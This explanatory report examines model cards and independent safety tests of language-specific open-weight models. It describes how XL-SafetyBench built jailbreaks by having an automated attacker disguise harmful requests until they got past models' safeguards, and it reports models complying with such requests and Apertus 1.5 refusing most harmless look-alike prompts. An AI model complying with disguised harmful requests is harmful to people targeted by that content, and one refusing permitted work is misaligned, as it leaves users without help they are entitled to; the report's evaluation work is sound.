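The card does include results from AnswerCarefully, a Japanese safety test, with GPT-5.4 judging answers to 336 questions. The thinking versions scored between 3.58 and 3.70, slightly above OpenAI's small open-weight model (3.39 to 3.55) and below GPT-4o (4.00). The card omits the scoring scale and has no score for the instruct model, even though it is that model's card. If the instruct model did skip preference training, its score could be quite different from the others.

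On its website, LLM-jp's *Release* asks people to use the models appropriately and on their own responsibility, following a Japanese government guideline of December 2025. This tells deployers who is responsible but not what might go wrong. According to NII, larger LLM-jp-4 models are due in Japan's 2026 fiscal year. Their release would be a good time to correct the card.

### Jais 2 and K-EXAONE: safety scores without an explanation

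Of the eight model cards, the two for Jais 2 have the fullest lists of intended and inappropriate uses. Inception advises against medical, legal, financial or safety-critical decisions without human oversight, which a deployer can act on. Some of the other advice is harder to follow, because Inception recommends the model for chat assistants but describes handling personal information as inappropriate, and people often tell chat assistants personal things.

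The cards also report a "harmlessness" score from AraGen, a test of general ability in Arabic. Jais 2 70B scored 80.53, ahead of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (71.92) and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (68.58). Readers may conclude from this score that about a fifth of Jais 2 70B's answers were harmful.

A deployer can learn very little from the harmlessness score about how a model responds to a harmful request, because the score mostly measures how often the model is right. For all three models, it matches the correctness score to two decimal places. On the 8-billion-parameter model's card, the two scores are within one point of each other for 13 of the 14 models. This is probably because a wrong answer gets no points for harmlessness, while nearly every correct answer gets full points.

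The developers did more safety work than these cards suggest. According to its contents list, the technical report, *Jais 2 family*, has a nine-page safety chapter covering data preparation, fine-tuning and prompting. When MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that helped develop Jais 2, announced the model, it described a "comprehensive safety-first framework" supported partly by continuous user feedback. The cards don't mention this framework or say where to send feedback.

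*Jais-13b-chat*, Inception's older card for the first Jais chat model, is better in this respect because it mentions safety-oriented fine-tuning and additional guardrails. Inception also wrote a section on bias, risks and limitations, but put it in the *Terms of Use* for Jais, where someone downloading the weights from Hugging Face is unlikely to look.

Of the eight models, only K-EXAONE 2.0 has a card that gives the model's own results on dedicated safety tests. LG AI Research released it on 31 July 2026 under a South Korean government programme for sovereign models, with results on 24 benchmarks, two of which concern safety.

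| Model | KGC-Safety | ROK-Fortress |
|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 99.8 | 89.5 |
| K-EXAONE (first version) | 96.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 92.0 | 86.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82.8 | 47.6 |

The card doesn't explain what either test measures, in which language, or who judged the answers, and leaves the details to a technical report. Reporting two scores still helps, because the first K-EXAONE looks almost perfect on KGC-Safety but gets only 60.9 on ROK-Fortress. A deployer who had seen only the KGC-Safety score would have been far too confident. The new model scores 99.8, but it too could do much worse on a third test.

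The card's list of limitations is much less informative. It warns that the model, "like all existing language models", may give inappropriate, biased, ungrammatical or outdated answers. This would apply equally well to any other model, so it doesn't help a deployer choose or configure this one.

LG AI Research also forbids "malicious activities" that may lead to inappropriate outputs, such as entering illegal information. Taken literally, this would prohibit a careful deployer from testing whether the model refuses harmful prompts. LG presumably doesn't intend that, but an explicit exception for safety testing would remove the doubt.

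### Apertus 1.5: results that arrived later

The Apertus 1.5 model card lists five tests of safety and bias, and one of how well the model follows its system prompt, but gives no results for any of them. When the models came out in July 2026, Swiss AI promised a technical report within weeks, but the report didn't appear until October. For about three months, people could download the weights but not see how the model had done on these tests.

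The card's paragraph on limitations states only in general terms that the output may be inaccurate, illogical or biased and that users should check important information. Readers can compare this paragraph with the team's measurements in the report by Xu and colleagues.

| Measure (%) | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, on social bias (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 80.5 |
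| ToxiGen, on toxicity (higher is better) | 70.4 | 81.8 | 62.5 | 86.8 |
| Toxic text in several languages (lower is better) | 4.7 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| Toxic text in English (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench attack success, mostly jailbreaks (lower is better) | 35.2 | 26.5 | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Wrong answers to short factual questions (lower is better) | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
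| Recognising that a made-up subject doesn't exist (higher is better) | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |

The card's warning that the content "may not always be factually accurate" is a considerable understatement. Out of 100 short factual questions about real subjects, the 8-billion-parameter model answered about 15 correctly and 72 wrongly, and declined the other 13. The questions are probably harder than most that users ask, and another language model judged the answers, but the error rate still matters to anyone planning to use the model as a reference work. Version 1.5 is much better at recognising when a person or thing doesn't exist, so its errors are now mostly about real people and things.

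On HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, the attack success rate for the smaller Apertus model fell from 35.2% to 26.5%. The rate for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, which is about the same size, was 1.6%. A deployer may still prefer Apertus for its open training data or its Romansh, but would have to add more protection.

In the multilingual test, the toxicity of the models' text rose by more than half for the smaller model and nearly doubled for the larger one. The smaller model's 7.9% was the highest of the seven models compared. Xu and colleagues describe toxicity as low throughout, which is fair in absolute terms, but the model card should include the multilingual result because the model's main attraction is its range of languages.

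Version 1.5 of Apertus accepts images, which gives users another way to make harmful requests. On a test of such attacks, the smaller model failed 38.0% of the time. Of four other models of similar size, three failed between 18.0% and 25.1% of the time, and EuroVLM failed 52.1% of the time. The team places Apertus within the normal range for its size, but it had the second-highest failure rate of the five.

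The model card doesn't mention that later training made both models far more cautious. On the hard part of OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after its first stage of instruction training to 81.5% at the end. The larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. The team treats these figures as a trend, not as a true over-refusal rate, because some of the prompts deserve a refusal.

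One of the tests named on the card, MultiJail, is missing from the report's main table of safety results. MultiJail measures resistance to harmful requests in several languages, so a deployer outside the English-speaking world would probably look for its results first.

The report has a section on limitations that is much more specific than the card. Besides factual errors and over-refusal, the team reports that:

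- the training data for following instructions covers only a few dozen languages, and nobody has evaluated the model's quality in the many less common languages it learned from
- the models sometimes claim that another company made them, mostly in languages with less training text, which version 1.0 did not do
- the models can't use outside tools while in thinking mode
- the smaller model often makes only one tool call when a task needs several

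The limitations section leaves out the model's weakness to jailbreaks, which appears only in the chapter on test results. The model's weaker health advice in Serbian is covered in an appendix. A busy deployer who read only the limitations section could conclude that the main safety problem was too much caution.

### Is a technical report enough?

Developers can reasonably argue that a model card is only an introduction and that the detail belongs in a technical report. A report has room to explain how a test worked and how far to trust the result, and the Jais harmlessness score shows how misleading a number can be without that explanation. Keeping the same information in both places also leads to contradictions as models change.

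This defence works only if there is a report, and several of these models were released without one. Sarvam AI's blog post has no safety results. At the end of April, the Qwen3 Swallow card still listed a paper on training details as due "in March". In late June, the medical model's card also listed the paper as forthcoming. Early adopters of Apertus 1.5 had to choose a model, and perhaps build a service on it, before the results came out.

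Where a report exists, deployers have to know that it contains information they need. The card for Jais 2 70B mentions the model's report only as a reference for academics to cite, and does not indicate that it has a chapter on safety.

Length is another obstacle. The Apertus report runs to more than 130 pages, most of them about data, training and computing. An engineer at a bank or ministry can find the relevant pages in an afternoon, but a teacher or small charity probably won't try. People who download a compressed or fine-tuned copy from someone else are probably even less likely to reach those pages, since they see that person's card first.

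Developers have two better reasons for leaving results off a card. First, attackers might benefit, which is why the Apertus team keeps its manual test criteria private. But attackers can't learn how to do anything from an overall success rate, and many jailbreaks are public already. Second, a developer can't know how people will use the model, and the same weakness may be trivial in a translation tool and serious in a health service. That is a good reason not to call a model "safe" on its card, but also to publish the evidence, because only the deployer can judge what it means for a particular service.

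Ideally, the card would give the few results that could change a deployer's decision, and the report would explain how the developer got them. This needn't take much space, since LG fits two safety scores into a table and the medical Swallow card gives a useful warning in four sentences. There is some evidence to reassure developers who worry that a frank card would put people off. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, the new cards were moderately associated with more downloads. They didn't test whether cards reporting bad safety results would have the same effect.

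### An example for Apertus 1.5

The statement below illustrates what a short residual-risk section for the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 could look like. Swiss AI has not published it. The evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, except for the rate at which the model refused harmless requests, which Neuwinger and colleagues measured. Neither group wrote the advice in the last column.

| Remaining risk | Evidence | What to do |
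|---|---|---|
| Users get round the refusals | 31.5% of known jailbreaks worked, against 1.3% of direct requests | Install a guard model; the release includes no output filter. Don't connect the model to private files or payments. |
| Harmful requests that use images | 38.0% succeeded | Turn image input off unless the service needs it. |
| Wrong facts | 71.5% of short factual questions answered wrongly, 15.2% correctly | Have the model answer from your own documents, and show users the source. |
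| Refusal of harmless requests | About 25% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Try at least 100 real questions from your service first. Give users a way to reach a person. |
| Weaker safeguards in Serbian | Less consistent warnings on health and refusals on defamation | Ask a native speaker to test it. Send health questions to qualified staff. |
| Untested languages | Manual safety tests covered only English, German, French, Italian and Serbian | Treat every other language as untested, and run your own tests before launch. |
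| Financial, legal or election advice | No specific tests | Block these subjects, or have a specialist check the answers. |
| False claims about who made the model | Seen mostly in languages with less training text | Name the model and its developer on the screen. |
| Modified copies | Fine-tuning can remove the refusals | Repeat your safety tests after any fine-tuning or compression. |
| Failures nobody has found yet | Limited testing before release | Keep a record of incidents, and report them to the email address on the card. |

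## Do independent tests find these models safe and culturally aware?

Two studies from 2026 tested language-specific models on harmful requests. Both also tested Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, and got very different results. One found that it gave unsafe answers to 92.0% of harmful prompts. The other found that 99.5% of its German answers and 99.4% of its Bulgarian answers were safe. The results differ mostly because of how the testers chose their prompts and who judged the answers.

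The 92.0% figure comes from *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), in which Choi, Kim and colleagues tested ten leading international models and 27 "local" ones, three for each of nine countries. The researchers work for AIM Intelligence (an AI security company), Microsoft, South Korea's AI Safety Institute, the Korean telecoms company KT, BMW, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, an Indian law firm, and universities in Munich, Ankara and Seoul.

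The group is fairly independent, but KT, which presented the benchmark to the Korean press (서, 2026, *KT, AI 안전성·문화적 민감성 평가 벤치마크 'XL-SafetyBench' 공개*), also makes a Korean model, Mi:dm 2.0. 서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*, lists Mi:dm 2.0 alongside its domestic rivals. The team tested models from two of those rivals, SK Telecom and LG, but not Mi:dm.

### What XL-SafetyBench contains

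The benchmark has 5,500 test cases for ten countries, each paired with one language: the United States, France, Germany, Spain, South Korea, Japan, India (Hindi), Indonesia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (Arabic). Each country has 450 harmful prompts and 100 everyday scenarios that test cultural awareness. The local models answered only the cases for their own country.

The harmful prompts fall into five categories: crime, self-harm and dangerous advice, hate and discrimination, socioeconomic conflict, and political misinformation. Each category has five subcategories that are the same everywhere, such as phone scams, and five that are specific to the country.

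One of the Korean subcategories is *jeonse* fraud. Under a jeonse lease, the tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of paying monthly rent, and gets it back when the lease ends. A landlord who hides the debts on a building can collect a deposit that the tenant will never recover. Testers who only translated English prompts into Korean would miss this crime, because it depends on a Korean way of renting.

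The team produced the harmful prompts in three steps:

1. A language model searched the web for harms specific to each country, and two native speakers chose the best candidates.
2. Language models wrote openly harmful requests for each of the 50 subcategories. The native speakers selected three per subcategory, which gave 150 requests per country.
3. An automated attacker disguised each request until it got past the safeguards of a target model. The team used three targets (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 nano, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) and collected one successful attack per target.

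The cultural scenarios hide a local problem inside a request about something else. For example, many people in Turkey consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. In one scenario, a user who doesn't know this mentions a plan to do so as a minor detail of a longer task. A culturally aware model should point out the problem.

All 20 native speakers had lived in the country for at least 15 years, and ten were also authors of the paper. They discarded any candidate that either of them considered invalid, for instance because no native speaker would write that way.

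### The three measures, worked through for Sarvam-105B

An automated judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, sorted the responses to the harmful prompts into three groups. An unsafe response gives harmful information or at least partial help. A neutral-safe response is irrelevant or incoherent. In a true refusal, which the paper calls "ideal safe", the model recognises what the user wants and declines. The first two groups give the two main safety measures:

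$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe responses}}{\text{valid responses}} \times 100$$

$$\text{Neutral-safe rate} = \frac{\text{irrelevant or incoherent responses}}{\text{valid responses}} \times 100$$

Valid responses exclude cases in which the model failed to produce an answer, for example because the prompt was too long for it. Since every valid response belongs to exactly one group, the share of true refusals is whatever remains:

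$$\text{True refusals} = 100 - \text{attack success rate} - \text{neutral-safe rate}$$

The cultural measure leaves out responses that did not engage with the scenario, so that a model which misunderstood the request neither gains nor loses:

$$\text{Cultural sensitivity rate} = \frac{\text{relevant responses that point out the problem}}{\text{relevant responses}} \times 100$$

Sarvam-105B returned an empty response to one of the 450 Hindi attacks, leaving 449 responses. Its published rates correspond to 156 unsafe responses (34.7%) and 7 irrelevant ones (1.6%). The remaining 286 (63.7%) were true refusals. It engaged with all 100 cultural scenarios but pointed out the problem in only 7, so its cultural sensitivity rate was 7.0%.

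CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, had a much lower attack success rate of 8.0%, but only 29.1% of its responses were true refusals. The remaining 62.9% were irrelevant or incoherent. These figures exclude 100 of its 450 responses, mostly because the prompts were too long for the model to read at once. Counting all 100 as successful attacks would raise the rate to about 28%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in French, the model scored 21.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests it is too weak to be much use for either harmful or legitimate tasks.

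### What the local models did

| Model | Country | Attack success | Irrelevant or incoherent | True refusals | Cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM | France | 8.0 | 62.9 | 29.1 | 0.0 |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 17.6 | 54.4 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| Kumru-2B | Turkey | 17.6 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 1.8 |
| Param2-17B | India | 24.2 | 72.7 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| SOLAR-100B | South Korea | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.9 | 23.2 |
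| Sarvam-105B | India | 34.7 | 1.6 | 63.7 | 7.0 |
| K-EXAONE-236B | South Korea | 45.6 | 3.6 | 50.8 | 30.0 |
| LLM-jp-4-32B | Japan | 59.3 | 39.6 | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | Japan | 84.9 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| A.X-K1 | South Korea | 90.0 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Trendyol-8B | Turkey | 96.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

All figures are percentages from Choi and colleagues. For the last four models, the refusal rate follows from the other two.

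Across the 27 local models, those that gave fewer unsafe answers tended to give more irrelevant ones, with a correlation of -0.81 between the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate. Choi and colleagues call this an "illusion of safety". Anyone choosing between two Indian models, Sarvam-105B and the BharatGen project's Param2-17B, on attack success rate alone would pick the wrong one. Param2-17B has the lower rate, but it refused 3.1% of the attacks, while Sarvam-105B refused 63.7%.

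Sarvam AI publishes no safety results, so this test is useful outside evidence that its safety training had some effect. On the same Hindi prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than Sarvam-105B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed 48.7% of the time, considerably more often. The comparison is a little unfair to Google and OpenAI, because the team chose attacks that had worked against those companies' older models.

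The team tested both Sarvam models through the company's own online service. If that service has filters or hidden instructions, they may have caused some of those refusals, and a downloaded copy of the weights might refuse less.

LG's model card reports a very high score for the first version of K-EXAONE on one safety test and a much lower score on the other. In these results, the model refused about half of the attacks, which is closer to what the lower score would suggest. LLM-jp states in its model card that its models have not been tuned for safety, and a refusal rate of 1.1% suggests that deployers should take that statement literally.

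Almost all of the 27 local models did poorly on cultural awareness. Only K-EXAONE (30.0%) and SOLAR (23.2%) scored above 15%, and eight scored zero. Larger models did better, with an average of 13.8% for those with more than 50 billion parameters and 1.1% for those with fewer than 10 billion. The ten international models averaged between 37.7% (India) and 59.8% (South Korea) for the same nine countries, and 69.5% for the United States. Chae and colleagues similarly found that the Thai and Nordic models did no better on questions about their own regions than Llama 3 8B, the model they were built from.

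A low score doesn't prove that a model lacks knowledge of local customs. When the team asked the international models short, direct questions about the same customs, the models identified the problem 83.2% of the time on average. The rate fell to 49.9% when the problem was embedded in a longer task. xAI's Grok 4.20 dropped from 83.9% to 25.4%. The team didn't run the direct questions on the local models, so the scores may understate some of those models' knowledge.

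The measure also does not penalize false alarms. Every scenario contains a problem, so a model that added a cultural warning to every answer could score very well even if users found the warnings tiresome.

### How the international models compare

The gaps between the international models were even wider. The attack success rate averaged 2.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8% for Mistral Large 3, a French open-weight model. Cultural sensitivity ranged from 11.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

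Open weights alone don't explain why Mistral's and Meta's models did badly on both measures. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B is also open, and it had an average attack success rate of 18.1% and a cultural sensitivity rate of 60.4%. In Korean, it detected 73% of the cultural problems, more than twice as many as K-EXAONE. In Hindi, it detected 41%, against Sarvam-105B's 7%. For a deployer who wants downloadable weights and cultural sensitivity, this Chinese model looks like a better choice than any of the local models in Korea or India, provided they can afford to run a model that large.

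Resistance to attack and cultural awareness were mostly separate qualities. The two were correlated across all ten international models, but largely because of the three open-weight ones. Among the seven closed models, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant, so a developer can't cite a good refusal rate as evidence that its model understands the country.

These models were barely worse at refusing country-specific harms than shared ones, with attack success rates averaging 45.3% on the country-specific subcategories and 44.2% on the shared ones. The comparison probably understates the effect of local content, and so the case for local tests, because the team also put local banks, apps and laws into the shared prompts.

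### How far to trust the -0.81

Part of the correlation is simple arithmetic. The three shares add up to 100, so a model that gives irrelevant replies 70% of the time can't have an attack success rate above 30%, whatever its developers did. Some negative correlation is therefore almost built in. If the three shares varied equally from model to model, the correlation between any two of them would have to be exactly -0.5. (The variance of a constant sum is zero. With three equal variances $v$ and three equal covariances $c$, this means $3v + 6c = 0$, so $c = -v/2$.)

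The reported correlation is well below -0.5, mainly because many local models hardly ever refuse. When refusals are close to zero, the other two shares must add up to nearly 100, so a lower attack success rate can only mean more irrelevant replies. The refusal rates are more direct evidence of this than the correlation. Four of the seven local models with an attack success rate below 35% gave more irrelevant replies than true refusals. The other three, including Sarvam-105B, did not, so a low attack success rate isn't always misleading.

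Choi and colleagues attribute the irrelevant replies mostly to models failing to understand the prompts. This explanation is convincing for CroissantLLM and Kumru-2B, which both score about as well as guessing on general-knowledge tests. It is less convincing for SOLAR-100B and LLM-jp-4-32B, which scored 82.0% and 77.6% on the same kind of test but still gave irrelevant replies at least a third of the time. Those two models can clearly read Korean and Japanese, so they may have responded to the wording that disguised the harmful request and missed the request itself.

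The test set-up may be partly to blame for Param2-17B's results. Param2 is a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The team limited it to 4,096 tokens, compared with 60,000 for the Japanese reasoning model, and removed the reasoning before judging. If Param2 often reached the limit while still reasoning, the judge would have had little or no answer to assess.

Several other features of the study limit what its figures mean:

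- **The choice of prompts.** Every attack had already worked on at least one model. The attack success rates therefore describe resistance to proven attacks and say little about ordinary use. The local models in different countries also faced different prompts, so a Turkish model with a higher rate than a Korean one may just have had a harder test.
- **Excluded responses.** The team left out 167 of 12,150 responses from local models, 100 of them from CroissantLLM. This matters for that model but hardly at all for the overall pattern. Counting every exclusion as a successful attack changes the correlation from -0.81 to -0.79.
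- **Compressed copies.** The team ran the three Indonesian models in compressed form on ordinary processors. Many people do the same at home, but the original weights might behave differently.
- **No test of over-refusal.** The harmful prompts have no harmless counterparts, so the results don't show which models refuse too much.

The judge's errors are the hardest of these problems to assess. The team had one native speaker in each of seven countries check 100 responses to harmful prompts, and the judge, GPT-5.2, matched their labels 82.9% of the time. The team then ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, based on the observed error rates. The correlation averaged -0.81 and stayed below -0.766 in every simulation. But random errors matter less than systematic ones. A judge that consistently mislabels one kind of answer could shift the results for a whole language.

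The native speakers marked each response only as safe or unsafe, so nobody checked whether the judge could distinguish a true refusal from an irrelevant reply. The main finding of an "illusion of safety" depends on that distinction.

### Schützen: nearly everything is safe

*Schützen* (2026) reports far more reassuring results for Bulgarian and German. Its authors work at Sofia University, including its AI institute INSAIT, and at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. INSAIT develops BgGPT, the main Bulgarian model in the test, so the study is independent for most of the models but not for BgGPT.

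The dataset has 7,956 prompts, half in each language. About half are openly harmful requests, and a quarter are indirect ones that look innocent but are meant to elicit an unsafe answer. The last quarter are harmless questions that contain words like "bomb" to test for over-refusal. Bilingual annotators adapted most prompts from existing English and Kazakh collections, replacing names, places and events with local ones. They also added 315 prompts per language on regional subjects such as disputed history and ethnic tensions.

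The team tested 15 models, 12 each in German and Bulgarian. It concludes that all of them gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but its results show two exceptions. LLäMmlein, a German model built from scratch, scored 84.6% in German, and Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 scored 90.9% in Bulgarian. Claude 3.7 scored highest in both languages, with 99.9%. The largest BgGPT, with 27 billion parameters, came second in Bulgarian with 99.6%.

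BgGPT also did best on the 315 prompts about Bulgaria. Its two larger versions gave no unsafe answers, while Llama 4 Maverick gave one, the smaller Llama 4 Scout gave two and EuroLLM gave three. With so few failures, the ranking could easily change if the team ran the test again.

The regional prompts may also have been too easy, or the automated judge may have missed problems in the answers. LLäMmlein gave unsafe answers to between 10% and 29% of the German prompts in each of the five general risk areas, but to only 1% of the prompts about German sensitivities. A model with such weak safeguards seems unlikely to be nearly faultless on the most delicate local subjects.

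### Why both studies can be right

*Schützen* mostly tests how models respond to openly harmful requests, while XL-SafetyBench tests harmful requests hidden by disguises that have already worked on another model. Llama 4 Maverick can therefore refuse nearly all open requests and still comply with nearly all disguised ones. The MSafeTemp results for Apertus 1.5 show the same gap between open and disguised requests within a single study.

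The mix of prompts in *Schützen* also raises the models' scores. A quarter are harmless, so even a model with no safeguards would answer most of those safely. Direct requests are the easiest to recognise, and the eight safest models in the study did worse on indirect ones.

In *Schützen*, the most common kind of safe answer in both languages was general, harmless information rather than a refusal. Such an answer may be what the user needs, or it may be a vague reply from a model that missed the point of the question. The team tried to separate these cases with an automated judge, but its labels matched a human's only about half the time.

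*Schützen* is the better guide for a school or an office, where most harmful requests will be clumsy and direct, while XL-SafetyBench is more relevant to a public chatbot that strangers will try to jailbreak. Neither study provides much evidence about what happens when people first remove a model's refusals.

### Can an automated judge replace a person?

The differences between the prompts would explain most of the gap even if both judges were perfect, but the judge in *Schützen* was far from perfect. *Schützen* used Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, to label more than 95,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The model agreed with human annotators on 88.1% of a Bulgarian sample and 89.1% of a German one.

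A safety judge can easily reach high agreement with annotators when nearly all the answers are safe. The accuracy, precision and recall that *Schützen* reports for Bulgarian imply that the annotators considered about 11% of the sample unsafe and Llama Guard flagged only about 7% of those answers. A judge that labelled everything safe would have agreed with the annotators about 89% of the time, slightly more often than Llama Guard. In German, Llama Guard did better but still missed more than four-fifths of the unsafe answers.

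The true safety scores are therefore probably lower than the published ones, perhaps by several points. The size of the gap is hard to estimate because the human-labelled sample may contain a different mix of prompts and models from the full dataset. GPT-4.1 was somewhat better at finding unsafe answers, and using it for all the answers would have been better but more expensive.

Cohen's kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, avoids this trap. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

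$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For the harmful prompts in XL-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2 had a kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call substantial. For Llama Guard in Bulgarian, the published figures imply a kappa of only about 0.1, even though its raw agreement was higher.

| Test | Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
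|---|---|---|---|
| XL-SafetyBench, harmful prompts | GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 0.66 |
| XL-SafetyBench, cultural scenarios | GPT-5.2 | 87.6% | 0.75 |
| *Schützen*, Bulgarian | Llama Guard 3 | 88.1% | about 0.1 (calculated) |

The best evidence on how judges of model answers vary by language comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). It describes a test by a group of government bodies, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The testers put up to 699 prompts per language to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and people at the institutes then checked them.

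The automated judge and human annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). Japanese has plenty of training text, so a developer can't assume automated judging works just because a language is widely used. Jailbreaks caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the team tested them.

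The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. Accepting such answers makes models look safer than they are. In one example, a user asked about using a lock of hair they had from a named man for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test required. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the test and help the user carry it out.

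The Cantonese annotators found other flaws in the automated judge. It accepted answers that encouraged wrongdoing as long as they gave no detailed steps, and it did not account for regional context. A developer who relies on an automated judge for a small language could miss the local problems that a language-specific model is supposed to handle.

Vij and colleagues also observed that models answering in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would seem impolite. If a Japanese model politely changes the subject, XL-SafetyBench's automated judge might classify the reply as irrelevant when a Japanese reader would recognise it as a refusal. Some of the 39.6% of LLM-jp-4's replies that were judged irrelevant could be polite refusals. A few native speakers could check this by sorting 100 of them.

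To make judges more reliable without having people read every answer, the joint test recommends trying different judge models and instructions in each language and automatically sending borderline answers to a person. For a developer with one language and a small budget, a sensible minimum would be to have two native speakers label a few hundred answers, including many unsafe ones, and publish how many of the unsafe answers the judge caught.

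### Government tests are mostly unpublished

The joint test doesn't show how safe language-specific models are, because neither Mistral Large nor Gemma 2 is one. It also anonymises the two models' results, so a deployer can't use them to choose between the models.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, according to 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. But it published only the models' names and what it tested them for. The main exception is Kanana, from the internet company Kakao, whose evaluation the institute and a Korean standards body presented as the country's first for AI safety.

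People in the industry told 이 that the institute may have been reluctant to reveal how far the models in the government's sovereign AI programme trail the foreign ones. If so, this is a serious conflict of interest, since the same ministry oversees the programme and the institute. The public pays for the models and the tests, so it has a good claim to see the results.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, said in June 2026 that the institute would publish as much as possible from future evaluations unless the company refused, and that it might anonymise some models if a company asked. This would be an improvement, but a developer could still keep a bad result private. There is little reason to give developers of open-weight models that choice, because anyone can download the model and run the test again.

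In August 2026, Kakao reported that two small open Kanana-2 models were safer than models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, according to 변 (2026), in *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*. Kakao used its own testing platform, so confirming this would require an independent test.

XL-SafetyBench may be the closest thing so far to a published government test of language-specific open models. Two of its authors work at the Korean institute, and it reports results for three named Korean models, including a 90.0% attack success rate for SK Telecom's A.X-K1. However, it is a research paper, and the institute has not adopted those figures as its official assessment.

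## What can a developer still control once the weights are public?

SK Telecom could respond to A.X-K1's poor result by training a safer version, but it could not change the copies people had already downloaded. After a release, a developer's influence depends mostly on the terms it attached to the weights and on whether users follow its later announcements.

### What the licences forbid

A licence gives people permission to use, change and share a model, usually on conditions. An acceptable use policy lists what the developer forbids them to do with it. Developers combine the two in several ways:

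| Terms | Example | Forbidden uses | Who could act against a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 alone | Qwen3 Swallow | None | Nobody under the licence, though ordinary law still applies |
| Apache 2.0 with a use policy | Apertus | None in the 2025 policy | Swiss AI, against people who accepted the policy |
| Terms inherited from a base model | Llama 3.1 Swallow | Those in Meta's policy | Meta |
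| Responsible-use licence | BLOOM | A list of harmful uses | BigScience, and possibly whoever passed the model on |
| Non-commercial licence with a use policy | Cohere's open-weight models | Commercial use, and the uses in the policy | Cohere |

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence, lets anyone use and share the work for any purpose, as long as they keep the notices and state what they changed. The licence therefore doesn't prohibit using Qwen3 Swallow to run a scam, though doing so may break criminal law.

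Permissive licences are the most common. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% came with a use policy. (This is a different Chae from the one who tested national models.)

One argument is that a developer can't simply add a use policy to Apache 2.0, because the licence grants broad, unconditional rights and gives a complete list of conditions for passing a copy on. A developer that wants to limit use needs a different licence. That licence would not count as open source under the usual definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, which does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity.

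Chae and colleagues also question whether copyright, on which open-source licences rest, covers model weights. Copyright requires a human author, but a training run sets the weights, so courts may decide that nobody owns a copyright in them, though there is no settled precedent. If they do, licence terms would probably bind only people who had agreed to them as a contract, for example by clicking "agree" before downloading.

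Cohere, whose research arm made Tiny Aya, currently uses a custom licence that adds an acceptable use addendum to a modified version of CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use. A non-commercial licence keeps honest companies from building products on a model without permission, but it is unlikely to deter fraudsters, who already break more serious laws.

### BLOOM's licence of 2022

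BLOOM's licence is the early template for licences that restrict harmful uses. BigScience, a volunteer research project, released the model in July 2022, with 176 billion parameters and support for 46 languages. Under its Responsible AI License, or RAIL, anyone may use the model except for the purposes listed in an attachment. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) quotes one clause that forbids using it to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

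The restrictions also cover other people's versions of BLOOM. A developer who fine-tunes it may choose new terms for the result, but according to BigScience, those terms must include at least the original use restrictions. This is meant to let the licensor act if someone misuses the model.

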